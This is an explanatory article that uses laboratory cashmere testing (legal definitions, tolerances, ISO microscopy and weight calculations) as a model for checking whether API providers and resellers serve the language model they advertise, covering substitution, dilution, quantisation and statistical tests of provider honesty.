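# Cashmere testing as a model for checking which AI model is being served

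## False cashmere, swapped models and the conditions a test needs

Cashmere testing is the laboratory practice of checking whether a garment contains the fibre named on its label. It exists because cashmere costs many times more than sheep's wool and shoppers cannot reliably tell the two apart. Buyers of artificial intelligence now face a similar problem. A customer who pays for a particular language model receives only text, and the seller can produce some or all of it with a cheaper model. The textile trade has been buying and testing suspect garments since at least the 1980s. Its methods are an obvious pattern for checking models, provided that the conditions they depend on also hold for software.

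### Cashmere and its imitations

Cashmere is the soft undercoat that certain goats grow beneath a coarser outer coat. Herders comb or shear it off during a few weeks of moulting in spring, and the coarse guard hairs are then removed in a process called dehairing. *Facts About Cashmere, Camel and Wool*, from the international trade association the Cashmere and Camel Hair Manufacturers Institute (CCMI), gives an average yield of 0.1 to 0.2 kilograms of underdown per goat per year, compared with 2.5 to 4 kilograms of wool from a fine-woolled sheep. *Cashmere identification and testing* (2020), from the testing company SGS, puts cashmere at 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of the world's wool production.

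Cashmere's price reflects its scarcity. *每周质量报告丨“绵羊绒”竟一根羊绒都没有 个别团体自创概念误导消费者* (Zheng, 2026), a Chinese state-media investigation of wool sold as "sheep cashmere", gave prices of 600 to 800 yuan per kilogram for dehaired goat cashmere and 40 to 60 yuan for combed sheep's wool. The cashmere costs ten to twenty times as much, though the two fibres look much the same in a finished sweater.

Touch gives a shopper some information, but not enough. CCMI's *Cashmere Purchasing Guide* advises comparing a garment with a fine wool sweater, because "your fingers can tell the difference". *Effects of variation in wool fiber curvature and yarn hairiness* (McGregor, Doughty and colleagues, 2015) supports a weaker version of this claim. People wore forearm sleeves knitted from different blends of wool and cashmere, both 17 microns thick (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), and the sleeves with more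 cashmere felt softer. But the wearers followed a set protocol and had a control sleeve for comparison, and the wool had not been treated to feel like cashmere. Shoppers may be handling wool that was treated to deceive them. In Knight Ridder Newspapers' *Still special, but now within reach*, Kenneth Langley, who tested cashmere for CCMI, said processors had become skilled at giving wool the same soft feel.

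Laboratories can often measure a blend of two unlike fibres by dissolving one and weighing what remains. This method also fails for wool and cashmere, because both consist of keratin, a protein whose sulphur bonds make it insoluble in water and resistant to many chemicals. *Analytical Methods for the Identification and Quantitative Determination of Wool* (2023), a review of the field, concludes that neither selective solvents nor mechanical means can separate a mixture of the two. According to Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation, NITE (2020), the keratins of different animals differ slightly for genetic reasons but are similar enough that sellers have exploited the likeness in past frauds.

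Thickness doesn't reliably separate cashmere from fine wool either. CCMI puts cashmere at about 14 to 19 microns. Its *Definition of Cashmere and Superfine Wool* lists commercial grades of fine wool with maximum mean diameters from 11.25 to 19.75 microns, a range that includes all of cashmere's. The fibres do differ in the pattern of tiny scales on their surface. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American wool labelling, advised sellers in 2014 that a trained expert can distinguish the fibres by looking at those scales under a microscope.

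### Language models and the companies that sell them

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Each model therefore defines a probability distribution, P(y | x), over all the answers y it could give to a prompt x.

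Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call a provider honest if its answers follow this distribution for the *declared model*. The declared model is the model, version and configuration that the developer or provider says is being served, and the *served model* is the one that answers a given request. A single answer gives the customer only weak evidence of which model produced it, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt and different models can give the same answer.

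Most customers never have the weights of the model they use. They reach it through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. Whoever runs the API is the *provider*. This may be the developer or, if the developer has published the weights, any hosting company with suitable hardware. Many such companies host popular models. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that providers' prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8.

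Some companies in this market, called routers, run no model themselves. They forward a customer's request to a provider under their own account and relay the answer. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a separate one to the provider, so the customer cannot tell whether the returned text is the provider's response or a substitute. Many routers are well-known businesses that disclose where they send requests, but shadow APIs, which are unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests on to a developer's official model, do not. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growth of shadow APIs to high official prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions.

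Buying access to a model through an intermediary is ordinary, even for people who compare models. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, covered 18 models and reached seven of them through routes other than the developer's own API. Those seven included the models ranked first and last, and *SlopBench* did not audit the differences between routes.

### What the provider saves

A bigger model needs more memory and usually more computation per token, so it tends to cost more. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) lists the price of a million output tokens as $15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, $4.50 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and $0.19 for GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model sold through the router OpenRouter. The most expensive of the three costs nearly 80 times as much as the cheapest, a much wider gap than the one between cashmere and wool. These are list prices, and a company that hosts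 its own models has different costs. But a reseller who buys at list price keeps the whole difference on every request it secretly sends to the cheaper model.

A provider can also save more subtly by keeping the declared model but shrinking it through *quantisation*, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, which requires at least two 80-gigabyte graphics processors. At 4 bits it takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on one (*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, 2026). Lower precision can also let the same hardware produce more tokens. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports gains in peak output of 31 to 74 per cent for three models at 8 bits.

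How much the provider gains from 4-bit weights depends on how it runs the machine. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reports, based on one model, that they save memory but add no speed when a server works on 256 requests together. The customer would notice little loss in casual use. The same paper reports that 4-bit weights lower scores by 0.43 to 1.43 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by up to about four points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Serving a quantised copy is not fraud if the provider discloses it. Otherwise, whether it is fraud depends on whether the model's name covers quantised copies.

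### Substitution and dilution

*Substitution* means selling a different product under the declared name, and *dilution* means mixing a cheaper product into the declared one. Consumer officials in Tokyo have found both in cashmere bought online. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *商品テスト「インターネット通販で購入したカシミヤ製の繊維製品」結果概要*, on stoles and sweaters bought in 2009, records substitution in four items that were labelled as pure cashmere but were pure acrylic. The following year's test, on jackets and coats, found dilution. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *商品テスト「インターネット通販で購入したカシミヤ製のジャケット・コート」結果概要* describes a woman's jacket, labelled as pure cashmere and priced at 55,650 yen, that was only 69.8 per cent cashmere. The rest was 17.4 per cent yak, 8.9 per cent sheep's wool and 3.9 per cent raccoon dog, according to Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *事業者の表示物*.

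Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use the same two words for models and put both into one formula. Let P be the distribution of the declared model's answers, R that of a cheaper model, and ε the share of requests that go to the cheaper one. The customer then receives answers from

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

Honest service has ε = 0, substitution has ε = 1, and anything in between is dilution. One example of substitution is a shadow API endpoint sold as GPT-5 whose answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. For dilution, *API-TAIL* (2026) simulates a seller of Qwen3.8-27B that answers one request in ten with the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B.

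A seller who dilutes a product saves the share replaced multiplied by the difference in cost. If cashmere costs 700 yuan per kilogram and wool costs 50, a spinner who replaces a tenth of the cashmere in a yarn with wool saves 65 yuan per kilogram, or about 9 per cent of the cost of the fibre. A reseller who sends a tenth of its GPT-5.4 traffic to GPT-5.4-mini saves 1.05 dollars per million output tokens, or 7 per cent. These savings are small, but they recur on every kilogram and every million tokens, and the buyer is unlikely to notice. Nine in ten of the reseller's answers are genuine, and on simple tasks the tenth may look no different. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) makes this last point about providers that silently downgrade customers to a smaller model.

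The jacket's fibres are mixed throughout its yarn, so a small cutting contains goat, yak and sheep together. When a service mixes two models, each response still comes entirely from one of them. A response therefore corresponds to a single fibre, and a batch of many responses corresponds to the cutting.

Paying more does not protect buyers of either cashmere or model access. The cheapest item in Tokyo's 2009 test, at 1,975 yen, was pure cashmere, while one at 18,900 yen contained none. In a comparison by He and colleagues of providers serving the same open-weight models, the median correlation between price and accuracy was 0.05. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on a small set of mathematics problems ranged from 40 to 75 per cent across eleven providers.

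Differences like these do not establish fraud, because a test can show what the customer received but not why. The provider may have misconfigured its software, or it may send requests to another model when the declared one is overloaded, a possibility that Cai and colleagues raise.

### Five conditions

A laboratory's finding about a sweater carries weight because of five conditions that people in the textile trade seldom need to spell out.

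1. The label has a checkable meaning. American law defines cashmere by the animal it comes from and by the thickness of the fibre, so a laboratory knows what it is looking for.
2. A measurable property separates the true product from its substitutes. Touch, solvents and thickness all fall short, but the scales do not: SGS gives the height of a scale's edge as 0.6 microns or more in wool and at most 0.4 in cashmere.
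3. The sample represents what other buyers get. CCMI's *Market Monitoring* describes how the institute buys labelled products in the market and cuts its specimens from those. The factory finished each garment without knowing who would buy it.
4. The seller cannot adapt to the test. A processor can disguise wool before it goes on sale, but the cloth will not turn into cashmere when a laboratory asks for it, and a shop cannot easily pick out the customer who intends to cut up the sweater.
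5. The product stays as it was when tested. A month later the same sweater holds the same fibres, so a second laboratory can repeat the measurement if the seller disputes the first.

It is not obvious whether the five conditions hold for a model served through an API. A model's name may not fix its version or numerical precision, and the answers of two closely related models may not differ enough to measure. The provider handles each request separately and knows which account sent it, so a tester's sample may not be typical, and the provider may be able to treat a test differently from ordinary work. It can also switch to another model overnight. The following sections examine each condition, beginning with what the label means.

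## What the label promises

A laboratory can identify the fibres in a sweater, but whether the label is false depends on what its words mean. Lawmakers have defined "cashmere" in a few lines. Nobody has defined the names of language models in this way, and researchers who test models disagree about which changes turn one model into another.

### The legal definition of cashmere

The American definition is in the U.S. Code's *Wool Products Labeling Act of 1939*. The Act lists the faults that make a product "misbranded". Any one of three is enough for a product sold as cashmere:

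- it is not the fine, dehaired undercoat of a cashmere goat (*Capra hircus laniger*);
- its fibres have an average diameter above 19 microns;
- cashmere fibres thicker than 30 microns make up more than 3 per cent of its weight.

The Act also caps the coefficient of variation of the fibres' diameters, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, at 24 per cent. Fibre that averages 19 microns may therefore have a standard deviation of up to 4.56 microns. If the diameters in such a batch followed a bell curve, fibres above 30 microns would make up about 2 per cent of its weight, just inside the limit. The 30-micron rule thus seems aimed mainly at batches in which dehairing left too many coarse guard hairs.

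Congress added these numbers in December 2006 for goods made from January 2007 onwards. The FTC's guidance of November 2003, *Cachet of Cashmere*, had no thickness limit. The 2014 version warns that not all fibre from a cashmere goat counts as cashmere, and that sellers should label the rest as wool. Goat undercoat averaging 20 microns, which the 2003 guidance did not exclude, is now wool under American law, although the fibre is no different.

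The same amendment defined grades for fine wool. Wool sold as "Super 100's" must average 18.75 microns or finer, and any wool that fine may carry the label. Fineness determines only the grade; the fibre is wool because it grew on a sheep. To be called "cashmere", a fibre must come from a particular animal and also meet set measurements. CCMI's *Labelling* lists fibre-labelling rules built on similar principles in the European Union, Japan and China.

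### Tolerances

The U.S. Code sets no numerical tolerance for wool products, but it excuses a deviation from the stated percentages if the seller proves that it came from "unavoidable variations in manufacture" despite due care. The FTC generally implements this by applying the 3 per cent tolerance that the Textile Act allows for other fabrics. A sweater labelled 80 per cent wool and 20 per cent cashmere would normally pass with 18 per cent cashmere, but not with 15. The tolerance does not protect a seller who deliberately mislabels a product.

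The FTC allows no tolerance for a label that claims 100 per cent of one fibre. It reasons that a second fibre in a supposedly pure product must have been added on purpose. That may not always be true, since a mill that spins wool and cashmere on the same machines could leave stray fibres of one in the other. But the rule is simple for a laboratory to apply, and it makes the business that chose to claim purity responsible for keeping the fibres apart.

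Selling a blend is legal if the label gives the percentages. The FTC forbids labels that say only "Cashmere blend". It also forbids "100% Pashmina", because the Act recognises no fibre of that name. Some sellers use "pashmina" for very fine cashmere and others for a mixture of cashmere and silk, so a laboratory would have no definite standard to test the claim against.

### The "sheep cashmere" standard

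The Chinese word for cashmere, *yangrong* (羊绒), is easier to abuse than the English one. *Yang* can mean a sheep or a goat, and *rong* means down. In the textile trade *yangrong* means goat down, but since the 1980s some people in the business have also used *mianyangrong* (绵羊绒), "sheep's down" or "sheep cashmere", for a product from sheep. In the investigation that Zheng edited for the web, an official of the national wool-textile association told reporters from state broadcaster CCTV that this term is also shortened to *yangrong*, and that shoppers are likely to mistake the sheep product for goat down.

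In 2025 a trade association for livestock products issued a standard that defined "sheep cashmere" as the finer wool combed out of a sheep's fleece, with a diameter of 30 microns or less. The association had first proposed the text as an industry standard, due to take effect on 1 June 2025, but the authorities suspended it after objections from the trade. On 29 May the association issued nearly the same text as a "group standard", which associations publish for voluntary use. A regulator told CCTV that investigators found no sign that the association had approved a group-standard project or consulted anyone about it.

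Sellers did not follow even this loose definition. One shopkeeper told the CCTV reporters that "sheep cashmere" was pure wool, and another said it was wool combed more often to make it finer. An online shop's version was 5 per cent cashmere and 95 per cent wool. A trader in Jiaxing admitted that his contained no wool, because synthetic fibre was cheaper. In one shop the sweaters cost from under 100 to 200 yuan, while genuine cashmere sweaters started at about 300.

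China's national testing centre for wool and cashmere examined a sample of "sheep cashmere" under an electron microscope. The fibres ranged from 12.73 to 45.79 microns, and all of them had the scales of ordinary sheep's wool. The finest were thinner than most cashmere, and the thickest exceeded the association's own limit by half.

The textile trade names a fibre by the species it comes from, and an expert at the testing centre said that combing sorts wool without changing what it is. Chinese national standards reserve the word *rong* for the down of goats, camels and yaks. Coverage after Zheng's report advised shoppers to look for *shanyangrong*, "goat's down", on the label, because the national list of fibre names has no entry for "sheep cashmere". In September 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation ordered the association to withdraw its standard. By 5 November, according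 to a further follow-up to Zheng, the regulator had abolished the standard itself, finding that some businesses had used it in false advertising.

Fineness, then, is necessary for cashmere but not sufficient. The case also involves a kind of deception that a microscope alone cannot expose. A laboratory testing a sweater labelled "100% sheep cashmere" would have found sheep's wool, which met the association's standard for that label. The association had changed the definition without changing the product. The attempt failed because a national standard already existed and a regulator was willing to enforce it.

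### Three standards for models

A buyer who asks for "the same model" could mean at least three things. The strictest is the same weights and configuration, which means the provider runs the developer's released weights at the same numerical precision and with the same settings. A weaker standard is the same output distribution, which means every possible answer to every prompt is as likely as it would be from the declared model. The weakest is the same performance, which requires only that the served model do equally well on the tasks the buyer cares about.

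A provider that meets one of these standards will roughly meet the weaker ones too. Identical weights and settings produce almost the same distribution, and identical distributions produce the same average score on any exam. The reverse does not hold, because two unrelated models can get the same score while giving quite different answers.

The same-weights standard resembles the species rule for cashmere, since it concerns what the product is and where it came from. The same-performance standard resembles "Super 100's", because any model that was good enough could use the name. A customer may care only about performance, but researchers usually care about more than that. Cai and colleagues give the example of a scientist who relies on a particular model's capabilities and whose findings may be invalid if another model answered.

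Five common changes show where the standards disagree.

| Change | Same weights and configuration? | Same output distribution? | Same performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy of a 16-bit model | No | No, but close | Usually |
| Added system prompt | Weights yes, configuration no | No | Depends on the prompt |
| Changed sampling temperature | Weights yes, configuration no | No | Worse if the temperature is high |
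| Fine-tuned variant | No | No | Worse, equal or better |
| Router that picks among models | Only if the name covers the router | Not that of any single model | Depends on the models it picks |

Cai and colleagues compared several models with copies quantised to 8 bits. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent and its copy 77.8. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2-72B and its copy both scored 86.8 or 86.9. The small Llama-3-8B lost more, falling from 20.4 to 15.2 per cent on harder mathematics. On a test of graduate-level science, the copy of Llama-3-70B scored higher than the original, by 33.2 to 29.6, but this was probably luck because the test has only 198 questions. A buyer who wanted equal performance would accept most of these copies.

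Researchers disagree about whether serving such a copy is honest. Cai and colleagues list the copy among the models that a cheating provider might substitute. *API-TAIL* counts hosts as ordinary honest providers if they advertise 8-bit weights, but puts those that serve 4-bit weights in a separate group. It makes more sense to compare a host's copy with the developer's own release than to require a fixed number of bits, because developers release models at different precisions. OpenAI published GPT-oss-120B with most of its weights already at about 4 bits, so a host that serves it that way has changed nothing.

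A system prompt is text that the provider or the customer places before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. If a provider quietly adds a system prompt s to the user's message x, the customer receives answers from P(y | s, x) instead of P(y | x). The answers may differ even though the weights are the same. An instruction to be polite might do little harm, but an instruction to keep every answer under fifty words would ruin a request for a long report. An added prompt violates the same-weights standard only if "configuration" includes the system prompt, and many providers do not disclose theirs.

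**A changed temperature.** For each possible next token the model computes a score, called a logit. The software turns the logits ℓ into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T).

A lower temperature (T) raises the probability of the most likely tokens. If only two tokens are possible and their probabilities are 75 and 25 per cent at T = 1, they become 90 and 10 per cent at T = 0.5, and about 63 and 37 per cent at T = 2. The output distribution therefore depends on the temperature as well as the weights, so a label that gives only the model's name does not fully specify it.

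Zhang and colleagues exclude changes to temperature and reasoning effort (how long a model works on a problem before answering) from their definition of cheating, arguing that such changes earn the seller nothing extra when customers pay by the token. This is reasonable for a reseller that charges that way, but it fails for a flat monthly subscription, where the provider saves money on every token the model does not produce. The argument also ignores customers who ask for a particular temperature and do not get it. *API-TAIL* found hosts that ignored the temperature setting.

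**A fine-tuned variant** has had further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. It may be better at the customer's task, but Cai and colleagues still list it as a substitute. They warn that fine-tuning and quantisation can both affect a model's safety or introduce biases unintentionally. A mathematics exam would not reveal such a change. Customers can test only the tasks they think of, which is the best reason not to accept equal performance as sufficient.

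When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its system card described the version in ChatGPT as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router, a program within OpenAI's own service that chose between them for each request. Smaller "mini" models took over when a user reached a usage limit. Customers who got an answer from a mini model had no grounds for complaint because OpenAI had announced the arrangement.

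This has the same form as the dilution formula, Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, but here the developer discloses the mixing without disclosing ε. The label on a cashmere blend must state its percentages, whereas a developer can send more requests to the cheaper model and keep the same name on the service. No test against the label could catch the change, because the label doesn't specify a share. The developer controls what the service's name means, just as the sheep-cashmere standard sets what "sheep-cashmere" means.

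### Cai and colleagues' formal statement

Cai and colleagues chose the same-distribution standard and stated it as a choice between two hypotheses. With P(y | x) again standing for the declared model's distribution, let Q(y | x) be that of the provider's service, and π the distribution from which the tester draws prompts. Then:

H₀ (honest provider): Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x drawn from π.

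H₁ (substitution): Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x) for some prompt x drawn from π.

The tester collects answers from the service, usually along with answers from a trusted copy of the declared model, and decides whether to reject H₀. Because H₀ concerns only things a customer can observe, the tester doesn't need to see the provider's computers, and the provider's motive doesn't matter.

It also makes the promise depend on π. A provider that served the declared model for questions in English and a cheaper one for questions in Thai would satisfy H₀ for a tester who wrote only in English. Whether a service keeps the promise can vary with the prompts, so the tester's prompts should resemble the customer's. Fibre laboratories have a similar problem with a coat whose sleeves and body are made from different cloth, but they can cut a piece from each.

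The greater difficulty is that H₀, like a label claiming 100 per cent, fails at the smallest departure. The FTC could justify this strictness by saying that a second fibre must be deliberate, but small differences between copies of a model arise unintentionally. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on their own machines and compared them with commercial services, using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. The texts should in principle have been identical, but in 100 prompts they never matched exactly. The probable causes are differences in providers' software and tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen and so alter the rest of the answer.

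Such differences are common. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of providers selling the same model and found detectable differences in 14, which they attributed to quantisation and to the low-level programs that do the arithmetic. *KBF* (2026), which presents another method for checking resellers, also warns that prompts, sampling settings and serving software can all change a model's outputs. If H₀ were read literally, nearly every host of an open-weight model would fail the test, including those that had done nothing wrong.

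*API-TAIL* replaces the single declared distribution with a set C of legitimate configurations. A provider is honest if its answers could have come from the declared model under at least one configuration in C:

H₀′: for some c in C, Q(y | x) = P_c(y | x) for every prompt x.

Its set has 16 to 19 configurations for each model and type of request. They cover several temperatures, a default system prompt, different precisions, and penalties that discourage the model from repeating itself. The penalties are included because an earlier study by the same team found that the developer's own service applied one. Without them, the test would have indicated that the developer was not serving its own model.

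The set C serves the same purpose as the FTC's tolerance, and a test that allows for honest variation needs something like it. But Congress wrote the cashmere definition and the FTC publishes the tolerance it applies, while each research team writes its own C. If C is too small, honest hosts fail, but if it is too large, a provider can degrade the service considerably and still pass, much as a 30-micron limit let almost any wool count as "cashmere". A court or regulator that wanted to use such a test would have to decide who defines C.

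### What developers declare

Developers do give some of the information a standard would need. Many sell API access under two kinds of name, an alias and a dated name. OpenAI could point its alias "gpt-4o" at a newer release, while "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" referred to one release. A dated name is a much better label because the customer knows which version to expect, but it does not specify the numerical precision, the serving software or any text the provider adds to the prompt.

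For an open-weight model, the label can be almost complete, because anyone can run the published weights and see how they behave. But of the 26 services that *API-TAIL* treated as ordinary honest providers of two such models, some advertised 16-bit or 8-bit weights and others stated no precision. Cai and colleagues want providers to publish exact model versions, including any quantisation.

Closed models have no public weights to compare with. Developers usually publish a system card at release, which reports how the model did in tests of ability and safety but often leaves out how it was built. OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size or architecture in its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. For such a model, "the declared model" can only mean whatever the developer's own API serves under that name, so *KBF* uses the official API as its reference when it checks a reseller.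 This works against a dishonest reseller, but it cannot show that the developer is serving the model described in its system card.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose models on the market to document them. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out three measures companies can use to meet the duties. The duties are mandatory, but signing the code is voluntary. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, the documents must cover matters such as the model's architecture, parameters, inputs, outputs and licence. Regulators and businesses that build on the model receive somewhat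 different versions.

The code comes with a template, and the template's entry on authenticity is the part of these rules closest to the problem of checking which model is being served. In IBF Solutions' copy, *Model Documentation Form*, the developer lists the model's name, its public versions and any model it was fine-tuned from, and supplies evidence of "provenance and authenticity" where available. For downloadable weights, the suggested evidence is a secure hash, a short string computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. For a model sold as a service, it is the service's web address.

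A hash fits the same-weights standard well because anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and compare. But a customer of a hosting company never receives the file, so the customer can't use the hash to check which weights the company has loaded. The web address is even weaker evidence, since it identifies only the service's official access point, not the model behind it. The form marks this entry for the AI Office and national authorities, not for the businesses that buy access.

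California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the models that require the most computation. When such a developer releases a new model, or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, it must publish a report that includes the release date, supported languages, kinds of output and intended uses. The largest developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The Act does not define how much modification is substantial, so it is unclear whether an 8-bit copy or a fine-tuned variant needs a new report.

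Neither law requires proof that the model answering a request is the one described in the documents. Both apply mainly to developers, and a reseller that only passes on another company's model would normally have no documentation duty under either. Customers can still turn to general consumer law. The U.S. Code treats misbranded wool as a deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act, and that Act's ban on deception is broad enough to cover a seller who charges for one model and supplies another. But the FTC would first have to establish what the seller had promised by using the model's name, whereas for a sweater it can start from a definition in microns.

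## How a laboratory measures the fibres

To check a sweater against that definition, a laboratory has to find out which species the fibres came from and how thick they are. Usually a trained operator examines about a thousand short pieces of fibre under a microscope, one at a time, and then calculates how much of the sweater's weight came from each species.

The procedure is International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard 17751, *Quantitative analysis of cashmere, wool, other specialty animal fibres and their blends*. Part 1 (2023) describes the method for a light microscope, and Part 2 (2023) for a scanning electron microscope. Both apply to loose fibre, yarn and finished products.

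### From sweater to slide

Under Part 1, a technician takes three 5 by 10 centimetre pieces from a knitted fabric, avoiding ribbed areas such as the cuffs, and keeps half of each piece as a spare. The technician unravels at least 25 lengths of yarn from the other halves, or 50 if the yarn is worsted, a smoother type made from combed fibres. One cut through the middle of each length gives snippets about 0.6 millimetres long. The technician stirs these into liquid paraffin to spread them evenly, puts some of the mixture on a glass slide and lowers a cover glass onto it. No paraffin may squeeze out at the edges, because it would carry snippets with it.

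The laboratory cuts the yarn only once, because a second cut could take two snippets from the same hair. A fibre's chance of lying across the cut is proportional to its length, so the number of snippets from each animal reflects the total length of that animal's fibre in the yarn, whether it consists of many short hairs or fewer long ones.

When a woven cloth has one kind of yarn running lengthwise and another running across, the technician analyses the two yarns separately and combines the results according to how much each weighs. In dark fibres, the dye hides the surface from a light microscope. The laboratory may strip the colour first, but it has to disclose this in its report. Stripping can change the diameter of the fibres and, if done badly, can also mislead whoever identifies them.

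The microscope magnifies the snippets 500 times, so a fibre 16 microns wide appears 8 millimetres wide on the screen. The operator works across the slide in parallel lines to avoid measuring any fibre twice, and records each fibre's type after comparing it with reference pictures. The operator also measures the width of at least 100 cashmere and 100 wool fibres, or of every fibre of a type if the slide holds fewer. The laboratory prepares two specimens in this way, with at least 1,000 fibres between them, and where possible gives them to two operators who work independently. It reports the average of the two results unless they differ by more than 3.0 percentage points, in which case it tests a third specimen and averages all three.

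### Identifying a fibre by its scales

The scales on an animal fibre are flat cells that overlap along its length. Operators look at how closely the scales are spaced, the shape of their edges and how far each edge stands up from the surface. Edge height is the most useful of these for telling wool from cashmere, but also the hardest to see. By SGS's figures, the edge of a wool scale may be only 0.2 microns higher than that of a cashmere scale. *Microscope Analysis of Animal Fibre Blends*, Ainsworth and Zhang's paper on how SGS trains its operators, gives about 0.3 microns as the smallest detail that the best light microscopes can resolve.

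An operator with a light microscope cannot measure the height of a scale reliably and has to judge the fibre mainly by the pattern of its scales. The pattern is not fully clear either, because light passes through the fibre and casts shadows from the scales on the far side across those on the near side, and because only a layer 1 to 2 microns deep is in focus at any time. The advantage of light is that it shows the inside of the fibre, including grains of pigment and the medulla, a central channel that some fibres have.

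A scanning electron microscope shows only the outside of a fibre, but in far more detail. Part 2 of the ISO standard calls for snippets of 0.4 millimetres. The technician suspends them in a solvent, dries them on a glass plate and picks them up with adhesive tape on small metal stubs. A machine then coats the snippets with a very thin layer of gold or another metal. The microscope sweeps a beam of electrons over the coated surface and builds an image from the electrons the beam knocks out of the metal. Ainsworth and Zhang put its resolution at about 2 nanometres, a hundredth of the 0.2-micron difference between the two kinds of scale. Part 2 requires two sets of at least 600 fibres.

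In 2000, the International Wool Textile Organisation made scale height a rule in its Test Method 58 (IWTO-58). Under this method, a fibre is wool if its scales are more than 0.55 microns high. Wortmann, Phan and Augustin (2003), in *Quantitative Fiber Mixture Analysis by Scanning Electron Microscopy*, explain that the operator first identifies 150 fibres. Depending on the result, the laboratory then does a simple purity check, a count of two components or a full analysis by weight.

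Experiments with mohair, which also comes from goats, suggest that scale height works well. *Quantitative Fiber Mixture Analysis by Scanning Electron Microscopy* (Wortmann, 1991) reports a trial in which three laboratories analysed 21 blends of mohair and wool. Their results agreed well with the reference values, and most of the remaining error was random. The trial did not include cashmere, but the rule treats the two alike because both have low scales.

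For the same reason, an operator cannot use the rule to tell cashmere from other fibres with low scales. After ruling out wool, the operator must again rely on the shape and spacing of the scales, and on judgement, to tell cashmere from yak or camel. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Combining Untargeted and Targeted Proteomic Strategies for Discrimination and Quantification*, describe fine yak hair and brown cashmere as very difficult or even impossible to distinguish by microscope. So the yak in the jacket that Tokyo's officials bought was harder to identify than the wool.

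The first edition of the ISO standard, *Quantitative analysis of animal fibres by microscopy* (2007), was based on IWTO-58, but it did not treat the electron microscope as a replacement for the light microscope. It describes one form of microscopy as insufficient, because the electron microscope shows the surface well and the light microscope shows the interior. The 2023 edition recommends using both for difficult samples. Ainsworth and Zhang report that laboratories do most of their testing with light microscopes.

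### What diameter is for

It would be much easier to identify cashmere by thickness, because machines can measure thickness without an expert. *Genetic parameter estimation and genome-wide association study of fiber characteristics*, a study of American cashmere goats, used an optical analyser that manufacturers introduced in the early 1990s for wool but that also measures cashmere. The researchers did not need it to identify the fibre, since the samples came straight from the goats.

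Fibre diameter is a poor way to tell whether a garment of unknown origin is cashmere or fine wool, because their diameters overlap. Suppose a batch of cashmere averages 16 microns with a standard deviation of 3.5, a batch of wool averages 20 microns with a standard deviation of 4.5, and the diameters in each follow a bell curve. If a laboratory called every fibre under 19 microns cashmere, it would accept 41 per cent of the wool and reject 20 per cent of the cashmere. Moving the limit would reduce one error and increase the other. If the wool were a finer merino with the same average and spread as the cashmere, no limit would do better than guessing.

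SGS therefore trains its operators to ignore thickness at first. According to Ainsworth and Zhang, it shows them cashmere and wool fibres of equal diameter, including pairs of 10 microns and pairs of 20, so that they learn how the scales differ. SGS uses diameter only to support or cast doubt on an identification the operator has already made from the scales.

Laboratories still have to measure diameter for two other reasons. The first is to check the fibre against the legal limits. The second is to convert the operator's fibre counts into weights, because the percentages on a label refer to weight and thick fibres weigh more than thin ones.

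### From a count to a percentage by weight

All the snippets are about the same length, so a snippet's weight depends on its density and its cross-section. If the cross-section is roughly circular, its area is proportional to the square of the diameter, d². The average of d² over many fibres is D² + S², where D is the mean diameter and S the standard deviation. The total weight of the snippets of one type is therefore proportional to their number, N, multiplied by D² + S² and by the density, ρ. Part 1 of the standard gives the share of each type i as

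wᵢ = 100 × Nᵢ(Dᵢ² + Sᵢ²)ρᵢ / Σⱼ Nⱼ(Dⱼ² + Sⱼ²)ρⱼ,

where the sum in the denominator covers all the types in the specimen. An annex lists the densities.

Suppose an operator finds 900 cashmere fibres and 100 wool fibres with the diameters used above, and that the two have equal densities.

| Type | N | D (microns) | S (microns) | D² + S² | N(D² + S²) | Share by count | Share by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
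| Cashmere | 900 | 16 | 3.5 | 268.25 | 241,425 | 90% | 85.2% |
| Wool | 100 | 20 | 4.5 | 420.25 | 42,025 | 10% | 14.8% |

Wool makes up a tenth of the fibres but almost 15 per cent of the weight, because wool fibres are thicker than cashmere fibres. A laboratory that reported the wool's share by count rather than by weight would have made the garment look purer than it was.

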